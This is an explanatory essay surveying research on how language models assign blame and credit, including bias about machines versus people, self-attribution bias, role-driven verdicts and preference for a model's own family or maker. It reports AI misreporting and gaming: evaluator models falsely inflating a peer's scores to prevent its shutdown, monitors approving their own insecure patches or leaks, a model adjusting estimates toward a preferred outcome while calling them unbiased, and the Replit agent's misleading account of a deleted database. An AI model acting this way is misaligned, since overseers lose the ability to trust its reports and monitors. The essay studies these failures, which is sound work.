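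The models were harsher on the machine than on the human driver when the question covered both the car and its manufacturer, and often more lenient when it covered the car alone. Chu and colleagues suggest that this difference in wording may explain the inconsistent responsibility ratings. It also casts some doubt on the blame ratings, because the question about the human driver in the supermarket case left out the driver's employer. The study shows that GPT-4 treated the two cases differently, but not that it was biased against machines as such.

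Chu and colleagues also leave open whether the harsher ratings were unfair. Holding a new technology to a higher standard than a tired human can be reasonable, and doing so may push manufacturers to improve.

### What has changed in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the driverless-car study on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), reports two experiments on trust, run on eight models in mid-2024 and again on six newer ones in January 2026.

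In the first experiment, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm for 27 tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending music. All eight 2024 models gave the human higher trust ratings, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. They rated the machine even lower when the prompt called it an "LLM agent".

In the second, the models saw ten past predictions each from a human and an algorithm, alongside the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, yet the models, which had said they trusted people more, bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and in about 70% of trials when the task was to predict students' performance. When Bo and colleagues labelled both parties as algorithms in two of the tasks, the models showed no consistent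 preference, so the human label seems to have caused the preference for the algorithm.

By January 2026 much of this had disappeared. The newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4, had an average trust gap close to zero, and all of them rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance. They were also much better at spotting the stronger predictor. They still leaned towards the algorithm in their bets, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

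If stated trust can change direction in eighteen months, GPT-4's harshness in 2023 is poor evidence about an auditor in late 2026. It's also unclear how trust would affect blame. A model that treats algorithms as reliable might look for the human error first, or it might judge the algorithm's failure more severely on the grounds that the algorithm could have done better. The betting task resembles an audit in one way, since the model has to read a record of mistakes by a person and a machine and decide whose is worse. The 2024 models often wrongly favoured the machine, while the newer ones mostly choose correctly.

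### Judging by what each party did

A model with no attitude towards machines could also be unfair if it gives the facts the wrong weight. In *Actual or counterfactual*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested ten models on a scenario in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's force is their strength (the most force they could exert) multiplied by their effort (a percentage), and the lift succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. The model scores each contestant from 0 to 10 for blame or credit.

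Suppose the box weighs 7. One contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 30% effort, and the other has a strength of 3 and uses 100%. Each exerts a force of 3, so the lift fails. A judge who looks only at force would blame them equally, but most people would blame the first contestant, who could easily have lifted the box by trying harder.

Xiang and colleagues compared the models' scores with seven formulas for assigning responsibility. The best predictor of human judgements combined the effort people made with the effort they could have made. For seven of the ten models, the best predictor was force alone. The models' scores were close to people's when the lift succeeded and differed mainly when it failed. Larger models came closer to people on failures too, but most still relied mainly on force. The same group found a similar reliance on force in three models in *Language models assign responsibility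 based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (2025), where the models also allocated rewards.

The models in the ten-model study date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the contestants was an AI system. But what an actor could have done is the *capacity* step in Malle and colleagues' path model. In the case of the deleted database, an auditor that considered only what each party contributed might blame the approving agent equally whether or not it could have queried the database. This would put too much blame on a component that did everything its limited access allowed and too little on one that had broad access and didn't use it, so the overall effect on machines depends on the incident.

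### Favour towards AI

Several other experiments seem to show models favouring AI over people, though none measured blame. In one, reported in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents running on the small model GPT-4o mini play students at a boarding school. Each agent divided points between pairs of other students by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 split the points roughly evenly, and lower-numbered columns gave more to the agent's own group.

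When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group. Their average choice was between columns 2.8 and 4.7, depending on how many points the other group lost for each point their own group gained. One agent explained, "I want to support my own group member the most". When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, this favouritism disappeared, and the averages rose to between 6.7 and 7.0.

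The agents again shortchanged the group labelled human only after the researchers tampered with the agents' stored profiles or notes to make them doubt that any real person was taking part. In the strongest version, the averages fell to between 2.2 and 6.0. This is a security problem because an attacker could plant the same doubt. But it is not much evidence of hostility to people, since the experiment has no case of agents shortchanging recipients they confidently took to be human.

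The result could still matter for audits. Models often have reason to suspect that an incident log is a test, especially if the names look like placeholders. If a model's fairness towards "the engineer" depends partly on believing that the engineer exists, it may treat the engineer worse in a simulated incident than in a real one. This is speculative, and nobody seems to have tested whether it happens with blame.

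In *AI–AI bias*, a 2025 paper in PNAS, Laurito, Davis and colleagues studied models' preferences in text. They had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to pick the option with the AI-written description. Better writing doesn't fully explain this, since the models preferred AI-written product descriptions more strongly than people did, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*.

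A model's preference for AI prose is weak evidence about how it assigns blame. The model can prefer a description for its style without having any view about who wrote it, and choosing a product doesn't require judging anyone's obligations or capacity. A model with this preference could easily write a harsh report about an AI agent. The preference might still affect blame indirectly. If the coding agent and the engineer each submit an account of the deletion, the auditor may find the agent's account more convincing because it reads like the auditor's own writing.

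*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that 11 models also favour AI as a subject. When asked for five recommendations on what to study, what career to choose, where to invest or what company to start, the models included AI in 75% of their lists. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised their salary estimates by about 10%, while the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. A model that favours AI as a field can still blame a particular AI agent, and may even judge it by a higher standard.

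### More blame or less?

Models seem to blame a machine more than a person for an accident when they rate the machine together with its maker, as in the driverless-car study. However, this evidence comes from two obsolete models, and some of the extra blame is probably aimed at the maker. When models rate the machine alone, limited evidence suggests they hold it less responsible than a person, because the models tested treated its lack of intention as an excuse and assigned some of the responsibility to developers and operators. When asked to choose between a person and a machine based on their records, older models favoured the machine, while newer ones do so only slightly, if at all.

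Deciding who is at fault in a log that contains both an agent and an engineer is a different task from all of these, and no experiment here shows which of the two a current model would be more likely to blame. A large, general bias against machines seems unlikely, given how much newer models differ from older ones on trust. A smaller bias could go in either direction, and might well reverse if the question were about "the agent and its developer" instead of "the agent". In a live conversation, a model may also side with the user against the agent, which would look like a bias against machines even if the model had none.

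## Do models excuse their own actions?

Developers often ask an agent to judge its own actions. Coding tools review their own changes, assistants decide whether their next action is safe, and after a failure, users usually turn first to the agent that failed. People judging their own actions tend to show some self-serving bias. Language models can show it too, but apparently under narrower conditions. When either an agent or a human user could be at fault, models mostly blame the agent, even when they are playing that agent themselves.

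*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases using invented management decisions. GPT-4o scored 0.59 for self-serving bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. This is only a hint that models excuse their own actions, because the models answered questions about imaginary managers and hadn't failed at anything themselves. It's more informative to let a model act and then ask it about the action.

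### One action in three framings

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation:

- In a fresh context, the action appears in the user's message, usually without an author.
- In the same-turn framing, the model produces the action and rates it within one response.
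- In the previous-turn framing, the action stands in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asks for a rating.

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier output. The researchers had models rate each action from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. They found the bias in every model they tested, though not in every combination of model and task.

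In one task, the models wrote patches (small code changes) for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. Khullar and colleagues picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many of the patches would be wrong. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

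When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn framing and 0.89 in the same-turn framing. At 0.89, GPT-5 rated the broken patch above the working one in about 11% of pairs, compared with about 1% in a fresh context. Most of the drop came from broken patches, for which accurate ratings mattered most. Their ratings rose more than those of working patches.

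I would expect the exact figures to depend a lot on the task.

A score of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a reviewer that only reads a patch to judge whether it will pass its tests. If a reviewer starts from a lower score, that score may fall by less.

In another task, models had to decide whether to approve patches that all contained a security flaw. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own work.

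The most extreme cases came from a simulated office in which an AI assistant handles email and can leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common. These ratings measure risk rather than blame, but they can affect whether a model assigns blame at all, because a model that sees no risk in its own leak sees no broken norm to assign blame for.

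Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently raise or lower the bias. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported a milder version of the same pattern. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

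Khullar and colleagues may also have missed one kind of excuse. In the computer-use tests, some models refused to accept that they had taken the harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one. The researchers left these cases out, which makes sense when comparing ratings, but a flat denial would matter more than a lenient rating in an incident report.

### Implied and stated authorship

Telling a model that it wrote a patch barely changes how it rates the patch. When Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in the user's message and varied only the stated author (the model itself, another model or nobody), a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own turn with no label.

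The bias is also mostly *on-policy*, appearing when a model judges what it has just produced. It is much weaker in *off-policy* judgements, where the model rates fixed material from elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. The bias therefore can't be explained by a follow-up question being a gentler way of asking for a rating, because a gentler question would have raised the ratings of anyone's patches. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then deploy a monitor that scores 0.89 on its own work.

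There are exceptions in both directions. In 200 prepared computer-use situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, models rated actions as less risky when the conversation attributed them to the models, although the models had not chosen any of them. Seven of the ten models rated prepared essays on ethical dilemmas more harshly on average when the essays were presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B's ratings were harsher by 2.42 points.

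*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports a much larger off-policy effect. The study placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, then let the model continue. Its "blind spot" measure is the share of the model's success rate that is lost when the error is in the model's own turn. For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering.

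Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. The tasks differ, so this does not necessarily conflict with the finding that longer reasoning did not help. Tsui did not ask the models for a verdict, so they had to interrupt themselves to correct the error. Ordinary chat models rarely see such corrections in training. In several standard training sets, the typical example contains no correction markers such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a rating, so their models had already started checking, but the check itself went wrong.

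The 64.5% figure also isn't the share of real mistakes that models overlook. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may have lacked the ability to catch the rest.

It's less clear how much a fresh context helps in ordinary reviewing. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) used 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors, and reported that reviewing in a new session beat repeated reviewing in the session that had produced the work. But a later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), found almost no difference between a new session and a single review in the old one. The new session scored 28.6% and the old one 27.1% on F1, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A gap this small could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Both scores are low, so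 bias had little room to lower them, and much more room to lower GPT-5's performance on its patches.

### Actor and reviewer

*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* tests how models decide who is at fault for a result, a step that comes after rating the action. It uses the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, a set of 200 short records covering ten areas, including coding, translation and customer service. In half of the records an agent works for a human user, and in the other half it carries out a planning agent's instructions. GPT-5.1 wrote the records, with instructions to leave the cause of the failure open.

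Six models judged every record twice, once after being told they were the agent in the record and once after being told they were reviewing another agent's work. Both times, the model had to choose between an internal cause, meaning the agent, and an external one, such as vague instructions or poor data. In a *standard flip*, the model blamed something external when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer, as actor-observer asymmetry predicts. A *reverse flip* is the opposite.

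Each row below covers 100 records. The last column subtracts reverse flips from standard ones.

| Model | Other party | Standard flips | Reverse flips | Agent blamed in both roles | External cause in both roles | All flips | Standard minus reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Human user | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | Human user | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | Human user | 17 | 1 | 79 | 3 | 18 | 16 |
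| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Human user | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 | 15 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | Human user | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 | 33 | 25 |
| QwQ-32B | Human user | 18 | 3 | 74 | 5 | 21 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | Planning agent | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | Planning agent | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | Planning agent | 23 | 5 | 32 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Planning agent | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 | 39 | 23 |
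| Qwen3-4B | Planning agent | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| QwQ-32B | Planning agent | 25 | 4 | 28 | 43 | 29 | 21 |

The paper's main finding is that changing the role changes the verdict in over 20% of cases for most models. But that total includes changes due to inconsistency. A model that switched randomly between two answers would produce about as many reverse flips as standard ones, so only the difference between the two counts is evidence of directional bias.

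Between agents, GPT-5 looks more biased than GPT-5.1 if all flips are counted (33 against 26), but less biased if reverse flips are subtracted from standard ones (13 against 20). Of GPT-5's 33 flips, 23 were in the standard direction and 10 in reverse. If inconsistency contributes equally to both directions, it accounts for about 20 of the flips and leaves 13. GPT-5's verdicts show the same difference of 13, since it blamed the agent in 43 records as the actor and in 56 as the reviewer.

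The directional effect is probably real for most of these models. Even GPT-5's split of 23 against 10 would be unusual if both directions were equally likely (p = 0.035 on a sign test). The exception is GPT-5.1 with a human user, whose split of 5 against 1 could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The paper takes this case as a sign that more capable models are less biased, but GPT-5.1 blamed the agent so often in these records that it had little room to flip. Between agents, its bias was about as large as that of much weaker models.

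It's harder to say which role causes the difference, because the benchmark has no neutral condition in which the model is neither the actor nor a reviewer. Models may make excuses when they are the actor, but they may also look for faults when they are the reviewer because the role calls for it. If the reviewer role explains the difference, the result is much less like self-serving bias.

The records also deserve some scepticism. In the published coding example, one agent asks another to clean up a file with "dead imports and unused functions". The second agent removes exactly those and reports that it has finished. The hidden summary describes this as an ambiguous failure, but the log shows no clear failure. A model forced to name a culprit here has little basis for choosing one except its role.

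The paper also tests failures with known causes, built from questions about financial reports. In each one, the agent either never received the evidence it needed or had the evidence and still answered wrongly. GLM-4.6 changed its verdict with its role in 52.7% of cases, but fewer than half of those changes were standard flips. QwQ-32B changed its verdict in 18.1% of cases, and most of those changes were standard flips (14.7% of all cases). But the prompts in this test explicitly cast the models as a defensive executor and a critical observer, so some of the asymmetry comes from the models following the prompts. The researchers then train a model to resist the effect of its role.

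Models can also judge others harshly for something they do themselves. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models used base rates, such as the share of doctors who are men, in their own estimates. Yet they condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, and more strongly than people do. However, no harm had occurred, and the models were judging a human rather than another AI system. They may also have objected more to the person saying such a thing aloud than to the reasoning.

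### When the other party is a user

The six models in the benchmark showed the opposite of a self-serving bias when a human user was involved. As actors, they blamed themselves in 55 to 95 of the 100 records with a human user, compared with 32 to 45 of the records with a planning agent. The most striking result came from GPT-5.1, which blamed the agent from both roles in 94 of the 100 records with a human user and never blamed an external cause from both.

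It could be fair to blame the agent more than the user when a request is unclear. The agent can often ask what the user meant, and it usually has some obligation to do so. A user who leaves out a detail may have no way of knowing that the agent will misread the request. In the path model, the agent then has more obligation and more capacity to prevent the failure than the user does.

The way GPT-5.1 wrote the records makes this more likely. Its instructions for the human-user records asked for a "casual but valid" request that leaves out only something "that seems obvious to a human". The agent had to be confident and polite, follow the literal wording and never act confused. The records describe a reasonable user and an agent that misses the obvious, although they are supposed to be cases in which either party could be at fault. A careful human reviewer might well blame the agent in most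 of them too.

GPT-5.1 also wrote the stories it judged, and may have recognized how it had constructed them. That can't be the main explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote none of the stories and still blamed the agent from both roles in 83 records.

The researchers instead suggest deference, saying that models "tend to side with the user". This is plausible because developers train models to please users. But a model in the reviewer's role isn't talking to the user in the record, and in that role GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in 99 of 100 records. If deference is the cause, it must be a general habit of treating the user's intention as the standard, not just politeness towards someone in the conversation.

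Deference to a user can also change the record that is later used to assign blame. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents tasks along with misleading advice from the user. The agents often presented the advice as their own idea, and first-person phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. An auditor who read only the agent's later reasoning would see the agent proposing the mistake and could blame it for the user's suggestion.

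The 94% probably comes mostly from the instructions for writing the records, and partly from deference. Calling the user a planning agent while keeping the rest of each record fixed could separate the two effects, but the benchmark doesn't do this. Its two halves contain different stories, so the fall from 94% to 42% when the other party is an agent is not evidence that GPT-5.1 protects humans because they are human.

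The hypothetical case of the deleted database has a similar structure, with the manager in the user's place. An auditor that habitually sides with the user would assign the manager little blame, which seems right in that case. But if the agent had asked which data to delete and the manager had told it to stop asking questions, the same habit would make the report unfair.

### Sharing credit and blame

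In both of these studies, a model judges an action or a failure in isolation. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* instead compares credit for success with blame for failure, using a game of shared risk played by 764 people and 800 simulated agents. The two players in a pair each pick a location. Riskier locations offer larger rewards but a higher chance of capture by a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices, and each player then rates their own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

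On average, people's share of the credit exceeded their share of the blame by 0.081, compared with 0.031 for the agents. Measured against the variation within each group, the two biases are almost the same size (0.48 and 0.43 standard deviations), because the agents varied much less than people did. The agents' smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that they are fairer.

Who showed the bias matters more than its average size:

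| Position in the pair | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer choice than partner | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Same choice as partner | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Riskier choice than partner | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

Among people, it was mostly the safer partner who avoided blame, and they had a decent argument for it because they had pulled the pair away from the predator. Among agents, the riskier partner claimed 0.656 of the credit but accepted only 0.568 of the blame. The agents' bias was smaller overall than people's but harder to justify, because a riskier choice contributes to a capture at least as clearly as it contributes to a large reward.

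All the agents ran on the same model, with prompts that gave them cautious, neutral or bold personalities. A bold agent may have been defending the character in its prompt. The agents played only with each other, so the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted more blame from a human partner, as the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark might suggest.

### Why would a model go easy on itself?

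In the coding task, at least, the bias seems to require both that the model recognises its own text and that the text appears in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues think some kind of recognition is involved, because the bias is much stronger on-policy. But recognition can't be enough, since GPT-5 judged its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh context, where the text was just as recognisable. Placement isn't enough either, since Claude Sonnet 4 didn't judge GPT-5's patches leniently when they appeared in its own turn.

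Commitment to an earlier answer is a better candidate explanation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them change their answer after advice from a supposed second model. Sometimes the model could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same tendency.

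The models weren't just copying the answer they were shown. In a test with very easy questions, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The tendency to keep a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt said that the answer came from another model. Style recognition can't explain this, because the answer was a single letter.

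That last result seems to conflict with the finding that stated authorship barely matters. Both results may occur because models try to stay consistent with answers they gave earlier in the conversation. Telling a model that someone else wrote its earlier answer would then make it easier for the model to drop that answer, but telling it that it wrote a patch in a user's message would have little effect because it has no earlier answer to defend. This is a guess, and the experiments used different models and tasks.

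Readers of *Self-Attribution Bias* on the discussion site LessWrong suggested other explanations. One asked how much of the effect comes from the rated content appearing twice in the context, and how much from the process that produced it. Repetition alone seems unlikely to explain the bias, because another model's patch would be repeated too. The process may contribute, since the same-turn framing had the lowest AUROC. But the bias also appeared in the previous-turn framing, where the researchers inserted the finished patch without the reasoning behind it.

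Another reader thought the model was successfully simulating a human weakness. Role-play fits the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark best, because there the prompt assigns the role and the model has taken no action that it could be committed to. It fits the other evidence less well. In the game of shared risk, the agents' bias appeared in the riskier partner, while people's appeared mostly in the safer one. And according to the meta-analysis that Malle and Knobe report, people show almost no actor-observer asymmetry on average. If models learn this asymmetry from human writing, they may learn it more from psychology textbooks that describe it than from how people explain their own failures.

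None of these explanations requires a model to intend to deceive. Khullar and colleagues stress that a monitor can overlook its own bad actions, as a scheming monitor would, without planning to. The action is the same in every framing, so this bias, unlike the apparent own-company bias in the supply-chain experiments, does not come from what the model can see.

Commitment would also help explain why agents sometimes confess too much. Kumaran and colleagues found that models weighed supporting advice almost correctly but reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as its stated accuracy warranted. So the same model can be stubborn about an answer it can see and still give way too easily when somebody challenges it. Replit's agent behaved similarly. It first gave a vague account of the missing database, then overstated the damage when it confessed after Lemkin accused it. One case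 can't confirm the explanation, and changing an answer about a city's latitude is very different from admitting to a deletion. But the case suggests that an agent's account of its own failure depends heavily on whether someone has already accused it, which none of these experiments tested with written reports.

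## Do models favour their own family, their maker or other AI systems?

An auditor can be biased about a failure it played no part in. Suppose the auditor in the deleted-database case runs on the same model as the coding agent, while the approving agent runs on a competitor's model. If the auditor favours its own *family* (the models one developer releases under one name, such as Claude or GPT), it will tend to shift blame from the coding agent to the approving agent. If it favours AI systems in general, it will shift blame from both agents to the engineer and the manager. If it favours the company that made it, it will play down anything that reflects badly on that company, such as training that left the model too ready to guess.

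A model's preferences for its own family, its maker and other AI systems can conflict, though people often treat them as one. A report on the Hugging Face break-in could shift blame from the agents to OpenAI by stressing that the company's monitors were not running. It could also shift blame from OpenAI to the agents by stressing that one of them carried on after noting that its actions were arguably unauthorized. Knowing that a GPT model "favours itself" doesn't help to predict which of these reports it would write.

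Anthropic's automated audits leave the same ambiguity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on the models' abilities and safety, defines one of its measures, self-serving bias, as differential treatment "favoring self or developer", so a single score covers both.

### The same model or family

A model shows *self-preference* when it favours text or systems that are its own or are described as its own. Much of the earlier research concerns models that grade text. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models favoured their own outputs over those of other models. They also cite *Play Favorites* (2025), in which Spiliopoulou and colleagues used expert annotations to separate bias from real differences in quality. In that study, GPT-4o and Claude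 3.5 Sonnet also favoured outputs from other models in their own families.

A model can show these preferences without knowing whose text it is reading. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) discusses two simpler explanations. The first is that a model may rate familiar text more highly. Language models work by estimating how likely each next word is, and writing that resembles a model's own is more predictable to it. The second is that a model favours a certain style, both in its own writing and in any text it judges.

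Under both explanations, a model would also favour text from an unrelated source if it sounded like the model's own. An auditor with this kind of self-preference might find one party's written account too convincing, but it would have much less reason to excuse that party's actions, particularly if the evidence was a plain list of commands.

A label swap tests for in-group bias more directly, because only the name changes. Anthropic has a practical reason to run one, since it uses Claude models to review the transcripts of other Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes such a test. A weaker model produced records of an agent at work, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Other Claude models then scored the safety of the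 behaviour on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another developer's leading model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores when it believed that Claude had produced the record, especially if the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) told it that it was Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between and showed noticeable favouritism in three of the test's four variants. An early version of Mythos Preview showed a difference of less than 0.1 points, which Anthropic could not distinguish from zero.

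In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to clearly favour transcripts attributed to Claude. The transcripts all contained unacceptable behaviour, and the preference was small, at 0.1 points out of 10. This is fairly consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stating who wrote a patch barely changed how models rated it.

An average difference of 0.1 points may be negligible, depending on how it is spread across transcripts. If the scores are whole numbers, it could mean that one transcript in ten gained a single point, which would rarely change a verdict, or that one in fifty gained five points, which could let serious misconduct through.

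The test also measures only the effect of the label. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognise its own work. A Claude auditor reading a real Claude log would see both the name and habits like its own. The graders scored one agent at a time, but an incident report has to compare several parties, and a slight preference could decide a close comparison.

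### The company that made the model

Lehr and colleagues found far larger preferences when the models had almost nothing to judge. They ran 72 experiments on eight models, using about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of the names after each word. A score of 1 means the model gave its own name to every good word and the rival's to every bad one, and 0.5 means no preference. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.867 and 0.984 against each of their rivals.

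GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers reached it through its API, the interface that lets other programs query the model. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website version had a system prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT, while the API version had no such prompt and did not know. When they asked the API version "Which version of Claude are you?", it readily answered that it was Claude 2.0. This gap allowed them to change the model's apparent identity with one line of text:

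| Set-up for GPT-4o | Score for GPT against Claude | Score for GPT against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 0.901 | 0.984 |
| API, with no statement of identity | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| API, with a statement that it is ChatGPT | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| API, with a statement that it is the rival | 0.004 | 0.002 |

When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Claude, it gave nearly all the good words to Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, showing no reliable preference between GPT and Gemini when the prompt identified it as GPT (0.556). The effect also extended to Kingo, a language model that no model could have read about because Lehr and colleagues had invented it.

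Lehr and colleagues also found that the models matched good words with their own companies and chief executives, and that this preference followed the identity given in the prompt instead of the true one. This counts against the most obvious explanations of bias towards a maker, which are that the company trained the model to speak well of it or that the training data contained a lot of flattering text about the company. A bias from either source should persist when the prompt gives the model a false identity. The result looks more like self-preference that spreads to whatever the model associates with itself.

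The models may have been playing a role. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference did not change. They also tried the prompt "You are not ChatGPT", which mentions the name without assigning the identity. This often strengthened the preference for the other model, which rules out mere exposure to a name as the explanation. The neutrality test is less convincing as evidence against role-play, because a model can adopt a role and still fail to follow a general request for neutrality. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, because developers commonly tell their models who they are and the report would be slanted either way.

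The size of these preferences is a poor guide to how an auditor would behave. When a model has to choose between two names with no evidence about either, a very slight leaning can decide every word on the list. A grader reading a transcript in which an agent gives itself extra permissions has evidence of what the agent did. This probably explains much of the gap between the scores here, which are near the end of the scale, and the difference of 0.1 points out of 10 in Anthropic's test, although the models were different too. But having something to assess doesn't remove the preference altogether, since Lehr and colleagues also found it when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology that had some link to the model.

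*Value Leakage* (2026) suggests how a preference like this could enter a report unnoticed. In one task, a donation depends on whether the model's estimate of a quantity falls above or below a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates repeatedly until the answer landed on the side with the better outcome, and also said the answer was unbiased. Cassel and colleagues add that the same study found Claude models favouring Anthropic. Most models showed less bias when they reasoned for longer, but this correlation is hard to interpret because models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the side with the worse outcome.

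Incident reports contain many estimates, such as how many customers lost data or how likely a confirmation step would have been to prevent the loss. If a model shifted these figures in its maker's favour, a reader checking for loaded verbs and missing actors would find nothing wrong. This is a conjecture, because these two studies tested associations, evaluations and estimates rather than blame.

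### Other AI systems

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter, Crispino and colleagues, provides evidence that models protect other AI systems. Models acting as evaluators misreported how well another model had performed when a low score meant that it would be shut down. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer. The evaluators learned about their relationship with the peer from documents in the test environment. All eight models in the study protected a peer in some way, and some went beyond misreporting scores.

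For anyone who relies on AI auditors, a false report is a different problem from a lenient judgement. Self-attribution bias affects the rating a model arrives at, so the model can be sincere and wrong. An evaluator in the peer-preservation study could have judged the poor performance correctly and then reported a higher score because of the consequences of a low one. Asking an evaluator to assess the work more carefully would help only with lenient judgement.

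It's also unclear whether the evaluators favoured AI systems because they were AI systems. *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026), a post on a Duke University website, stresses that the behaviour does not imply friendship between models, and gives two other explanations. Models may have absorbed human patterns of loyalty and survival from their training data. Or their safety training, which teaches them not to cause harm, may extend too far, so that they treat deleting a working AI system as a harm.

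If the evaluator is lenient because it is reluctant to cause harm, it should also be lenient towards a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and it should become more accurate when nothing depends on the score. Neither prediction would hold for a model that just preferred machines. In the database case, an auditor that prefers machines would protect the coding agent over the engineer, but one that is reluctant to cause harm might protect whichever of them had more to lose from the report.

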